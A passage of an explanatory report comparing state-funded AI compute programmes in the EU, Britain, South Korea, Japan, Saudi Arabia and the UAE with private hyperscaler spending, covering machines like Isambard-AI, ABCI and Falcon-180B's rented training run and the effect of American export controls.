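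Companies also doubt that the sites would find enough customers. In November 2026, Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* that Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, had set conditions for building a gigafactory because the tender promised too little use. Höttges has an interest in better terms. But Telekom was meanwhile spending nearly €250 million to double the number of chips at its AI data centre in Munich, after selling out the first stage. The company evidently saw enough demand for that expansion, but would not assume there was enough for a site costing over fifteen times as much.

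The tender lets operators fill the gap with large foreign customers, including the American cloud companies. Open Future objects that this could strengthen the same companies whose dominance in Europe the plan is supposed to reduce. Bidders that depend on a few big customers must present a plan to diversify. But those customers could keep control of the capacity they rent, and the services they run on it may be exempt from the site's sovereignty rules. In that case, a gigafactory would add computing power in Europe without necessarily giving European developers much more of it.

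The Commission wants the gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If each gigafactory gets the 100,000 chips the Commission originally planned, it will have half as many as Colossus, the largest American AI supercomputer, had in March 2025, although its chips will be newer and faster.

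## Britain, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states

While the EU was still looking for companies to build its gigafactories, several smaller AI powers were spending public money on compute in other ways. Britain built a national supercomputer, South Korea bought chips for companies to operate, Japan paid up to half the cost of private clouds, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rented chips from an American cloud. In 2023 an Abu Dhabi government institute used the rented chips for the largest training run of the early years, that of Falcon-180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times the training compute of GPT-3.

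### Britain's £900 million

In the March 2023 budget, Jeremy Hunt, the finance minister in Britain's Conservative government, promised around £900 million for two projects. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* describes them as an exascale supercomputer, which performs at least 10^18 FLOP per second, and an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of machines for AI researchers. A week later, the science minister George Freeman told Parliament that the investment was "subject to business case approval", as Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023) records.

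By 2024 the government had raised its pledges to £800 million for the exascale machine in Edinburgh and £800 million for the AIRR, and had committed £300 million of the AIRR money. In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, Labour shelved everything except that £300 million. The science department said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget (BBC News, *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*). By then, the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

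The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. This doesn't contradict Labour's account, because money left over in one year is not a budget for a multi-year project. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, went further and told a parliamentary committee that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), which was true of the funding but less true of the building.

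The Labour government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project in June 2025 with up to £750 million, and promised £1 billion more to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030. Construction began in Edinburgh a year later. In its autumn newsletter, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026), reported that the competition to supply the machine had opened at the end of July 2026. EPCC expects a winner to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to be running in the first quarter of 2028.

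The machine will therefore open about five years after Hunt's announcement. Leading AI supercomputers would become nearly a hundred times faster in that time if they kept improving 2.5-fold a year. Britain will also have a gap in its scientific computing, because UKRI, the national research funding agency, decided to close the old national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than 12 months before its successor arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls that decision inexplicable but sees one benefit in the delay, which has given researchers time to adapt many of their programs to GPUs.

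### Isambard-AI

The £300 million that survived paid for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the much smaller Dawn in Cambridge. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) explains how Bristol got its machine so quickly. In July 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could house a large AI system within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already preparing another supercomputer and had a site with up to 5 megawatts of power, in a car park on a science park. It proposed 3,000 chips. The government asked for as many as the power supply allowed, which was 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100 with an ordinary processor.

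The university signed a contract with the manufacturer HPE in mid-October 2023. It housed the machine in prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building, and the first 168 chips were running by the end of March 2024. The team expected to finish the rest that year, but the full machine officially started in July 2025, about 21 months after the contract. The project was still far quicker than Edinburgh's.

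Published costs for Isambard-AI vary with what they include. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give over £200 million for the hardware, data centre and power equipment, and over £300 million with electricity and staff for five or six years. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) gives £225 million, or about £41,000 (roughly $55,000) per chip, including its share of the building. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn together by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

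The university advertises 21,000 petaflop/s for training language models. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, evidently with sparsity, since it works out to nearly 4 petaflop/s per chip. At 16-bit precision without sparsity, the machine peaks at about 5,400 petaflop/s. At 30% utilisation, it could match GPT-3's training compute in a little over two days and do about 40 times as much in 90 days.

UKRI ranks applications by quality and awards time on the machine free of charge. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic researchers and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. No user gets the whole machine for 90 days. Olson describes a group at Oxford that is training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines, and one at Imperial College London that is building a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test.

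Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity and that some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. Free computing always attracts applicants, so high demand alone doesn't show that they lack alternatives. But in a May 2026 survey, 87% of users said they could not have done their work without the free access, which suggests that the machine is not simply replacing cloud services they would otherwise have paid for.

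An official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics is also favourable. The consultancy found 414 projects from 43 universities and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", according to Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. A companion study estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. Isambard-AI had been fully open for little more than a year, so most of that return must be a forecast.

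Another government-commissioned report, by the consultancy Technopolis, is harder to accept. As Salmon describes it, Britain currently needs 33–40 billion H100-hours of AI compute a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the current need would take about 4 million H100s running continuously. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year. The 15% may be a share of users or projects rather than of hours. If it is a share of hours, either the 15% or the demand estimate must be wrong by a factor of around a hundred.

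Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the TOP500 list between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the government paid £36 million for a machine with AMD's MI355X chips to expand Cambridge's part of the AIRR. The machine opened in June 2026 as Zenith.

The twentyfold expansion will be much harder. At Isambard-AI's price, £1 billion would buy about four and a half more machines like it, but the target requires the equivalent of about 19, so each pound would have to buy more than four times as much compute. Newer chips may provide part of that improvement by 2030, and the government could make the target easier to reach by counting speeds at lower precision.

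### The Sovereign AI Fund

In April 2026 Britain launched the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state venture capital fund for British AI companies. It typically invests £1–10 million in a company, and by July it had bought stakes in four. Unlike most of China's guidance funds, it can also offer computing time directly. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* lists six start-ups that received time on the AIRR machines at the launch and gives the maximum for a start-up as 1 million GPU-hours. In return, several of the six gave the fund the right of first refusal on future investments.

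One of them, Cosine, received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). At 30% utilisation, that comes to about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.7 times GPT-3's training compute. The grant is about 1% of the machine's annual capacity. Cosine could train a useful specialised model with that much compute, but not one that competes with the leading American models.

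Cosine plans to offer a model in early 2027 that banks, phone companies and weapons makers can run on their own servers. The model would give them a fallback if they lost access to an American one. Olson reports that this happened briefly in June 2026, when the White House barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. The chips in Bristol are also American, so the fallback would have limits, but an embargo on new chips would not switch off those already installed.

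The fund grants time on machines that Britain already had, so it changes who gets computing time without adding to the total. According to Salmon, the official evaluation found that capacity had met demand during the period it covered, but that the new allocations, particularly the fund's, were beginning to strain that capacity. Until the AIRR grows, each large grant to a start-up leaves less time for university researchers.

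### South Korea: from a stimulus plan to a national model

South Korea's early pledge was larger than Britain's but had less to do with training compute. In July 2020 the government announced the Korean New Deal, a programme of 160 trillion won (about $133 billion) to revive the economy by 2025. Its Digital New Deal was worth 58.2 trillion won, of which 44.8 trillion was to come from the national budget. Unlike China's "new infrastructure" total, this was mostly public money in an official plan.

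The plan had no separate budget for AI. The closest category, "data, network and AI", was to receive 31.9 trillion won from the national budget:

| Purpose | National budget, 2020–2025 (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Spreading 5G and AI through industry | 14.8 |
| Digital government services | 9.7 |
| Collecting and opening up data | 6.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.0 |

The 31.9 trillion won, about $27 billion, is therefore an upper limit on AI spending, and the true amount must have been much smaller. The best-known AI project was a "data dam", for which the government paid people to collect and label images, speech and text. This suited a stimulus plan that promised 903,000 jobs, since labelling data employs far more people than buying chips. In 2021, the internet company Naver presented HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model with up to 204 billion parameters, which it had trained on its own computers.

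South Korea began buying chips on a large scale only in 2025. That May, parliament approved 1.46 trillion won, a little over $1 billion, in a supplementary budget. The science ministry then chose three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install about 13,000 Nvidia chips, including roughly 10,000 of the new B200s. The state pays for the chips, and the companies house and operate them. Most of the capacity is for universities, start-ups and public projects, and the companies may use the rest.

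This arrangement meant the state did not have to build a data centre first. The price was about 110 million won ($80,000) per chip, including servers and networking. But the 13,000 chips are spread across different companies' clusters, so they cannot simply be used together on one model. The government's 2026 budget included another 2.1 trillion won for 15,000 more chips. In October 2025 the government announced that it would obtain more than 50,000 of the roughly 260,000 chips that Nvidia would supply to the country. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver were to take the rest.

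South Korea's government planned to build a National AI Computing Centre as a joint venture with private investors, but two rounds of bidding in 2025 attracted nobody. Companies disliked the original terms, under which public bodies would hold a majority of the shares and could require the private partners to buy out the public stake. After the government dropped these conditions, a group led by Samsung SDS applied to build the centre in South Jeolla province, with 15,000 advanced chips by 2028.

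The state also uses its computing power to run a competition. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The government gives the teams chips, data and help with hiring, and drops the weakest at regular reviews, with two due to remain by 2027. Teams must train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, the early favourite, partly because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also eliminated NC AI. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage continued, and the government later added a fourth team, Motif Technologies.

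SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, but only about 33 billion are active for each token. Training it on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, six times as much as GPT-3. LG's K-EXAONE has 23 billion active parameters and took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 11 trillion tokens. Both models used less training compute than Falcon-180B had more than two years earlier. But the teams had only a few months before the first review, and their models probably gained much more capability per FLOP because training methods had improved since Falcon-180B.

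The competition gives a few teams enough chips for large runs, which avoids a weakness of Britain's system, where hundreds of projects share one machine. But it is also riskier, because if no finalist builds a model that Korean companies prefer to the free Chinese ones, the state will have paid for several expensive near-copies of existing models.

### Japan: shared machines and half-price clouds

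Japan started earlier, setting aside 19.5 billion yen (nearly $200 million) in a 2016 budget for AI research facilities, including the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). The national research institute AIST opened this computer in August 2018. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had 4,352 V100 GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 550 petaflop/s. At 30% utilisation, ABCI could have matched GPT-3's training compute in 22 days, two years before OpenAI presented that model, but no one tried this on ABCI or on Summit in the United States.

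AIST added 960 A100s in 2021, then replaced the system with ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 of Nvidia's H200s:

| Version | Opened | AI chips | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | 4,352 V100 | 550 |
| ABCI 2.0 (extension only) | 2021 | 960 A100 | 300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024–2025 | 6,128 H200 | 6,220 |

ABCI's 2021 upgrade was small, and its total speed rose by only about half between 2018 and late 2024, while leading AI supercomputers were getting 2.5 times faster each year. Takano and colleagues acknowledge that the old system could not meet demand for generative AI in time. Researchers used ABCI to build Japanese language models such as PLaMo and Swallow, but Swallow was built on Meta's already trained Llama models, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

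ABCI 3.0 is slightly faster than Isambard-AI. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, it could perform about 46 times the computation used to train GPT-3. To make large runs easier, AIST planned to relax its limits on how many servers one job may use and how long a team may reserve them. Takano and colleagues also write that Japanese commercial clouds were growing with state help, so ABCI could shift its focus to harder national projects and start-ups.

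Japan's subsidies for AI computing come from the economy ministry, METI. Under a 2022 economic security law, the government treats cloud computing as a critical supply, alongside goods such as semiconductors and batteries. A company submits a plan for buying chips and providing computing services in Japan. If METI approves it, the state pays up to half of the investment. The company raises the rest, owns and operates the equipment, and has to earn its share back from customers.

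Sakura Internet, a data-centre company based in Osaka, received one of the first grants in June 2023. It planned to invest 13.5 billion yen (about $95 million) in more than 2,000 H100s, with a combined speed of about 2,000 petaflop/s. METI agreed to pay up to 6.8 billion yen of that, or about half. The planned investment comes to about 6.8 million yen ($48,000) per chip. If all 2,000 chips trained one model for 90 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 15 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-3.

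In April 2024 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved grants worth up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies. Sakura Internet was to receive up to 50.1 billion yen of this towards an investment of about 100 billion yen, which would bring the company's total to around 10,000 chips.

This kind of subsidy buys at least twice as much hardware as the public money would alone. The company also has a reason to keep the chips in use, which many of the Chinese local centres lacked, because it loses its own money if nobody rents them. In exchange, the state gives up control over how the chips are used. A subsidised cloud may spend most of its time running chatbots or image generators, which is good business but adds nothing to Japan's training compute.

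The government also supports some of the users. *SAKURAONE* (2025), a paper on one of Sakura's clusters, acknowledges support from a state programme for integrated health care. On a larger scale, METI's GENIAC programme has helped model developers pay for computing since February 2024. A subsidiary of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks used this support to train PLaMo-100B from scratch on about 2 trillion tokens. Training the 100-billion-parameter model took around 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times as much as GPT-3.

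Japan has since moved closer to the Korean approach. For the fiscal year that began in April 2026, METI planned 387 billion yen, about $2.5 billion, for domestic foundation models, related data and AI for robots. That is more than five times the total of the April 2024 cloud grants, though not all of it will go to compute.

### Saudi Arabia's $20 billion goal

In October 2020 Saudi Arabia launched a national strategy for data and AI with a goal of 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment by 2030. The government hoped to attract this money from Saudi and foreign investors and did not promise to spend it itself. The strategy also aimed for 20,000 specialists and 300 start-ups. None of these goals was for computing power.

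Saudi Arabia's early models were accordingly modest. The state data and AI authority, SDAIA, developed ALLaM, a family of models for Arabic and English. Training a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 70% of GPT-3's training compute. For larger versions, SDAIA continued training Meta's Llama 2, which avoided most of the computation needed to train from scratch.

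Saudi Arabia's larger computing plans date from May 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain. Humain took over ALLaM and agreed to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the first phase of a much bigger programme. Some of its partners, including Amazon and AMD, promised billions of dollars of their own. Investment on this scale could easily exceed the $20 billion goal set in 2020, but it would not be a result of that goal. By 2025 the Saudi state was supplying capital that the 2020 strategy had expected to attract from others.

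### Falcon-180B

The UAE produced a large model sooner, without waiting for a national supercomputer. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) began writing its training software in August 2022 and started training its first Falcon models that December. It released Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023.

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, report that the model has 180 billion parameters and that they trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives:

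6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

TII's own figure of 43,500 petaflop/s-days comes to the same amount. The breakdown by source on the model's information page, *Falcon-180B*, adds up to only 1 trillion tokens, probably because TII copied it from the page for the smaller Falcon-40B, which had a training set of that size. Training Falcon-180B took one and a half times as much compute as Google's PaLM and nearly ten times as much as BLOOM, which is about the same size. TII had learned from DeepMind's Chinchilla and used 19 tokens per parameter, compared with BLOOM's two.

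With the extra compute, Falcon-180B clearly outperformed PaLM and came close to its successor, PaLM 2, on the tests that Almazrouei and colleagues ran. They described it as one of the three best language models in the world, together with PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Its place in the top three is uncertain, because developers choose the conditions under which they test their own models and many companies had published little about theirs. But it was at least among the strongest models that anyone could download at the time.

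TII rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon Web Services. Middle East AI News' *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM* puts the total at about 7 million GPU-hours. At the A100's 16-bit peak, that many hours would yield 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, of which the training run used about 48%. This utilisation is high for a run of that size and suggests that the 7 million hours leave out failed attempts and experiments.

The price is not public. AWS's list price for a server with eight A100s was $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per chip, and customers who committed to three years paid about $1.45 per chip. The final run would have cost $29 million at the list price and $10 million at the three-year rate. Buying 4,096 A100s at $10,000 each would have cost $41 million, and a complete system would have cost around $90 million.

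### What renting allows

Renting let TII pay for chips only while it used them, since AWS bills each job by the second and doesn't charge for idle chips, according to its post on training language models. TII used 384 A100s for the earlier Falcon models and later scaled up to 3,136, then 4,096. Almazrouei and colleagues had expected to add chips during training, so they wrote software that could save the model on one arrangement of chips and resume on another. Buyers of a supercomputer, such as Bristol, have to choose its size at the start.

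The rented system was also simpler than a supercomputer. Data travelled between servers at 50 gigabits per second per chip, a quarter of the speed of the best systems of the time, and TII did not use an expensive shared file system. Almazrouei and colleagues found that the slower connections had only a limited effect on training speed once they had written their own program for dividing the model among the chips. A popular simpler method worked badly on AWS's network, so a country that rents hardware at short notice still needs engineers who can write such software.

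Buying is cheaper for a government that trains models continuously. Renting 4,096 chips without a break would cost as much as buying a complete system after a little over seven months at AWS's list price, or nearly two years at its three-year rate. When the lease ends, the renter keeps the model and its experienced staff but has no machine for later researchers.

Renting also leaves the supplier in control. A cloud company can raise its prices, give scarce chips to a bigger customer or withdraw a service, and it has to obey its own government. From 2023 the United States required licences to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared that they would pass on chips or computing time to China. The rules left ordinary remote rental largely untouched, so both countries could still rent chips when buying them became difficult. American lawmakers have since proposed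 extending the controls to remote access, which would let a president block rental too.

In May 2025 TII agreed to expand its work with its supplier, AWS, which already distributed several Falcon models, according to Amazon (2025). TII's models since Falcon-180B have been much smaller. The largest of the Falcon-H1 family, also released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

### Gulf data centres and American licences

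Both Gulf states now want the chips in their own countries. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a thousand times the power available to Isambard-AI. The state-linked company G42 is building the first large project there, Stargate UAE, which has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026.

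Construction depends on American licences. A preliminary agreement reported in May 2025 would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft had separately received licences for its own data centres in the UAE.

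Even 35,000 chips would make a very large machine by the standards of public computing. At about 2.5 petaflop/s each, they would have a combined 16-bit peak of nearly 90,000 petaflop/s, about 16 times that of Isambard-AI. But a licence only permits a sale, and it is unclear how many of the chips were in use by late 2026.

Having the machines at home would protect the Gulf states from some of the risks of renting, since local owners could keep using the installed chips if a supplier raised its prices or stopped selling new ones. But much of the planned capacity is for American companies and their customers worldwide. In Stargate UAE, the Emirati side would be more like a landlord than a model developer, and TII or any other local laboratory might still have to rent computing in Abu Dhabi from an American operator.

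## State money and the competition in training compute

From 2021 to 2023, the best-documented state-funded training runs used between a sixth and a seventeenth of the compute of the largest private runs of the same years, which put them roughly one to two years behind. The gap then widened because companies increased their spending on computing much faster than governments did. In 2026, four American companies plan to spend about six times as much as China expects all investors, public and private, to put into its computing networks in an average year.

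### State-funded and private training runs

The table pairs each state-funded model with the largest known private language model published in the same year. The last column converts the compute gap into time, assuming that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, an estimate Pilz and colleagues cite.

| State-funded run | Compute (FLOP) | Largest private run that year | Compute (FLOP) | Gap | Years behind |
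|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, China, 2021 | 5.2 × 10^22 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 17-fold | 2.0 |
| BLOOM, France, 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6-fold | 1.3 |
| Falcon-180B, UAE, 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 13-fold | 1.8 |

The figure for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG is calculated from its 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. Google hasn't published the compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so that figure is an outside estimate and could be well off. Falcon-180B compares better with GPT-4, which came out six months earlier and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by similar estimates, 5.5 times as much as Falcon-180B. PanGu-α's place is the least certain, and if the higher count of its training tokens is right, the gap was only 2.2-fold.

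The size of a country's pledges did not predict its place in the table. China had by far the largest headline figures of the three countries, yet PanGu-α was probably the furthest behind. France gave BLOOM computing time worth about €3 million, and Abu Dhabi's institute probably paid $10–29 million to rent computing for Falcon's final run. Unlike the PanGu-α team, the BLOOM and Falcon teams kept their chips for the whole run and had efficient software.

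State-funded projects fell behind in training compute after 2023. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the South Korean government supported with chips, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Falcon-180B. Outside estimates for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, are around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times as much as A.X K1. China Mobile's Jiutian took at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its funding came from a state-owned company rather than a government budget. Poleg charts training compute by country from a database of notable models. By August 2026, the United States and China together accounted for nearly all of the estimated total for leading models, leaving very little for Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf.

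### Who owns the machines

Data on training runs covers only what developers chose to publish, so records of the machines are also useful. Pilz and colleagues built the fullest public record of AI supercomputers. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and also searched country by country. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the resulting 2,500 or so possible machines by hand. They added entries from the TOP500 list, company announcements and reports of large training runs, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

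A machine qualified if it stood on one campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer. About 500 systems from 2019 onwards qualified. The researchers calculated the shares by owner and country from 470 systems, including some older ones, after removing duplicates, doubtful cases and machines that were only planned.

The speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2), while that of companies' machines grew 2.7-fold (2.5 to 2.9). Over six years, these rates multiply speed by 47 and 387 respectively, so if public and private machines started at the same speed, the public ones would end up about an eighth as fast.

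Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The remainder had mixed ownership or substantial government funding.

Governments fell behind because they bought less computing power, not because they got poor value for money. The two most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, a twelfth of the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan had about two and a half times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Colossus. Part of that advantage is misleading, because the cost estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three and El Capitan's AMD chips have less mature training software than Nvidia's. But national laboratories do get large discounts. The laboratories build a few machines for research, whereas a big technology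 company may build dozens to serve its users.

The United States had about 75% of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one based on 16-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues also describe the American total as almost nine times China's, but that figure uses H100 equivalents based on each chip's lowest supported precision. Chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic count for only half as much on that measure, and China evidently had more of them. The five-to-one ratio is better for the early 2020s, when most large training runs used 16-bit numbers.

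### What the count misses

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43% of the chips that Meta was thought to own, 3% of ByteDance's, less than 4% of Google's own chips, known as TPUs, and none of Apple's or Tencent's. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the private share was probably higher than 80%.

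The classification can overstate the private share because it counts any machine owned by a company as private, including those of China's state-owned telecom operators. But even if every Chinese machine in the dataset belonged to the state, companies elsewhere would still have at least 65% of the total.

The Chinese data have further problems. Official announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give a speed without saying how many bits each number uses in the calculations. Some give a combined total for several data centres in one zone, and others give only the number of racks. Owners also have reasons for secrecy, because earlier announcements of Chinese supercomputers had led to American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues withheld their methods for finding Chinese machines because some Chinese websites had vanished or started serving malware after public reports cited them.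 The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the same data project's figures for China as a lower bound.

Pilz and colleagues checked their Chinese total against one from the market research firm IDC. The comparison suggested that they had found 10–20% of China's 16-bit capacity in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as their coverage worldwide, so the country shares should be roughly right. But if they had found 20% of Chinese capacity and only 10% of American capacity, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be nearly ten to one. With the coverage reversed, it would be about two and a half to one.

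Newer estimates are based on chip sales and customs records, so they don't require finding individual machines. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures are similar by coincidence, since the first measures where chips are and the second measures who owns them.

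Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 900 times as many as Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI machine. This was a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's official capacity at the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflop/s, corresponds to roughly 1.6 million H100s, or 8% of the world total. These estimates use different methods but agree fairly well, so China's share was probably around a tenth.

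The largest private machine has moved further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Horinger has 81,000 H100 equivalents, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The trend measured by Pilz and colleagues would have reached that level only in mid-2027. El Capitan was 22% as fast as the first Colossus, but it is only about 4% as fast as Colossus 2.

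### China's plans beside company spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion. China's 4 trillion yuan forecast for computing networks in 2026–2030 averages $118 billion a year, about a sixth of the American companies' total, and the reported 2 trillion yuan plan for state-run data centres averages $59 billion a year, less than a twelfth.

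Chinese companies' own spending can't simply be added to the Chinese side, because the official forecast presumably includes much of it already. Xinhua reported that the forecast expects companies to provide most of the money. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That December, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Together, the two companies' yearly budgets equal more than two-thirds of the yearly value of the state data-centre plan.

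Land, labour and power are cheaper in much of China, but most of the cost of an AI data centre is hardware, which limits how far these lower prices narrow the gap. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts. At the $11.7 million per megawatt that Pilz and colleagues cite for building a data centre, the site would add about $3.5 billion, bringing the total to some $52,000 per H100. Building the same site in China for half the price would save only a sixth of that total. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100 equivalent by Epoch AI's estimate, about 50% more than Colossus, because Huawei's chips deliver less computing for the money. A dollar therefore seems to buy less training compute in China.

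Differences in what the figures count make the comparison even rougher. The American figures are four companies' planned worldwide spending for one year, and include warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. The Chinese figures are five-year forecasts that cover many payers and include networks. They probably leave out smuggled chips and computing rented from data centres abroad, two important sources for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes such rental as an option for Chinese companies.

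Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Customs records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

None of this is likely to close a sixfold gap. The two countries also have different aims for their money. The Semafor article *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects the main beneficiary to be the whole economy, as companies in every sector adopt AI. A network of computing hubs may serve that purpose well without giving anyone a machine that can handle a leading training run.

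### Private capital outran states

This view rests on a cycle that Pilz and colleagues describe. GPT-3 and its successors showed that large models could earn money. That attracted investment in bigger machines, which led to better models and more customers. Governments had no equivalent source of growth, because a research ministry doesn't receive more money when its supercomputer is popular.

In 2019, however, governments and universities still owned most of the capacity in the dataset, including Summit, the fastest machine. Summit is not known to have trained a model on GPT-3's scale, but lack of money can't explain this, because states already had the hardware and had not decided to use it that way. Money became the limit only later, when the leading machines cost billions.

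With that qualification, the claim holds for training compute, even for the UAE, which carried out the largest of the early state-funded runs on chips rented from a private company.

### Chips, power and guaranteed demand

A government can also affect training compute without buying any. American export controls are the best example. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them. It estimates that if the United States let China buy three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have a combined 16-bit peak of nearly 3 million petaflop/s, more than all the intelligent computing capacity that China reported in June 2026. The whole 2 trillion yuan plan would buy about 3.7 million H200s at Horinger's price. So one licensing decision, which costs the American government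 nothing, could affect China's computing power almost as much as five years of Chinese state investment.

The effect the controls have already had is harder to measure. China's share of performance in the dataset fell from about 40% in early 2022 to 15% in 2025, which fits the timing of the controls, but Pilz and colleagues suspect that the 40% may result from patchy data. IDC's totals suggest a more gradual change. China's capacity doubled in 2021, then grew by 68% in 2022, 60% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Growth had already slowed in 2022, when the controls applied only from October. The American boom after ChatGPT would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

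The controls have a clearer effect on chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The reported rule that state data centres must buy at least 80% Chinese technology guarantees demand for Huawei's chips, but this has limited effect because Huawei struggles to make enough of them. By contrast, Europe can buy the chips, but its promises to rent computing time had not produced any gigafactory contracts by early December 2026.

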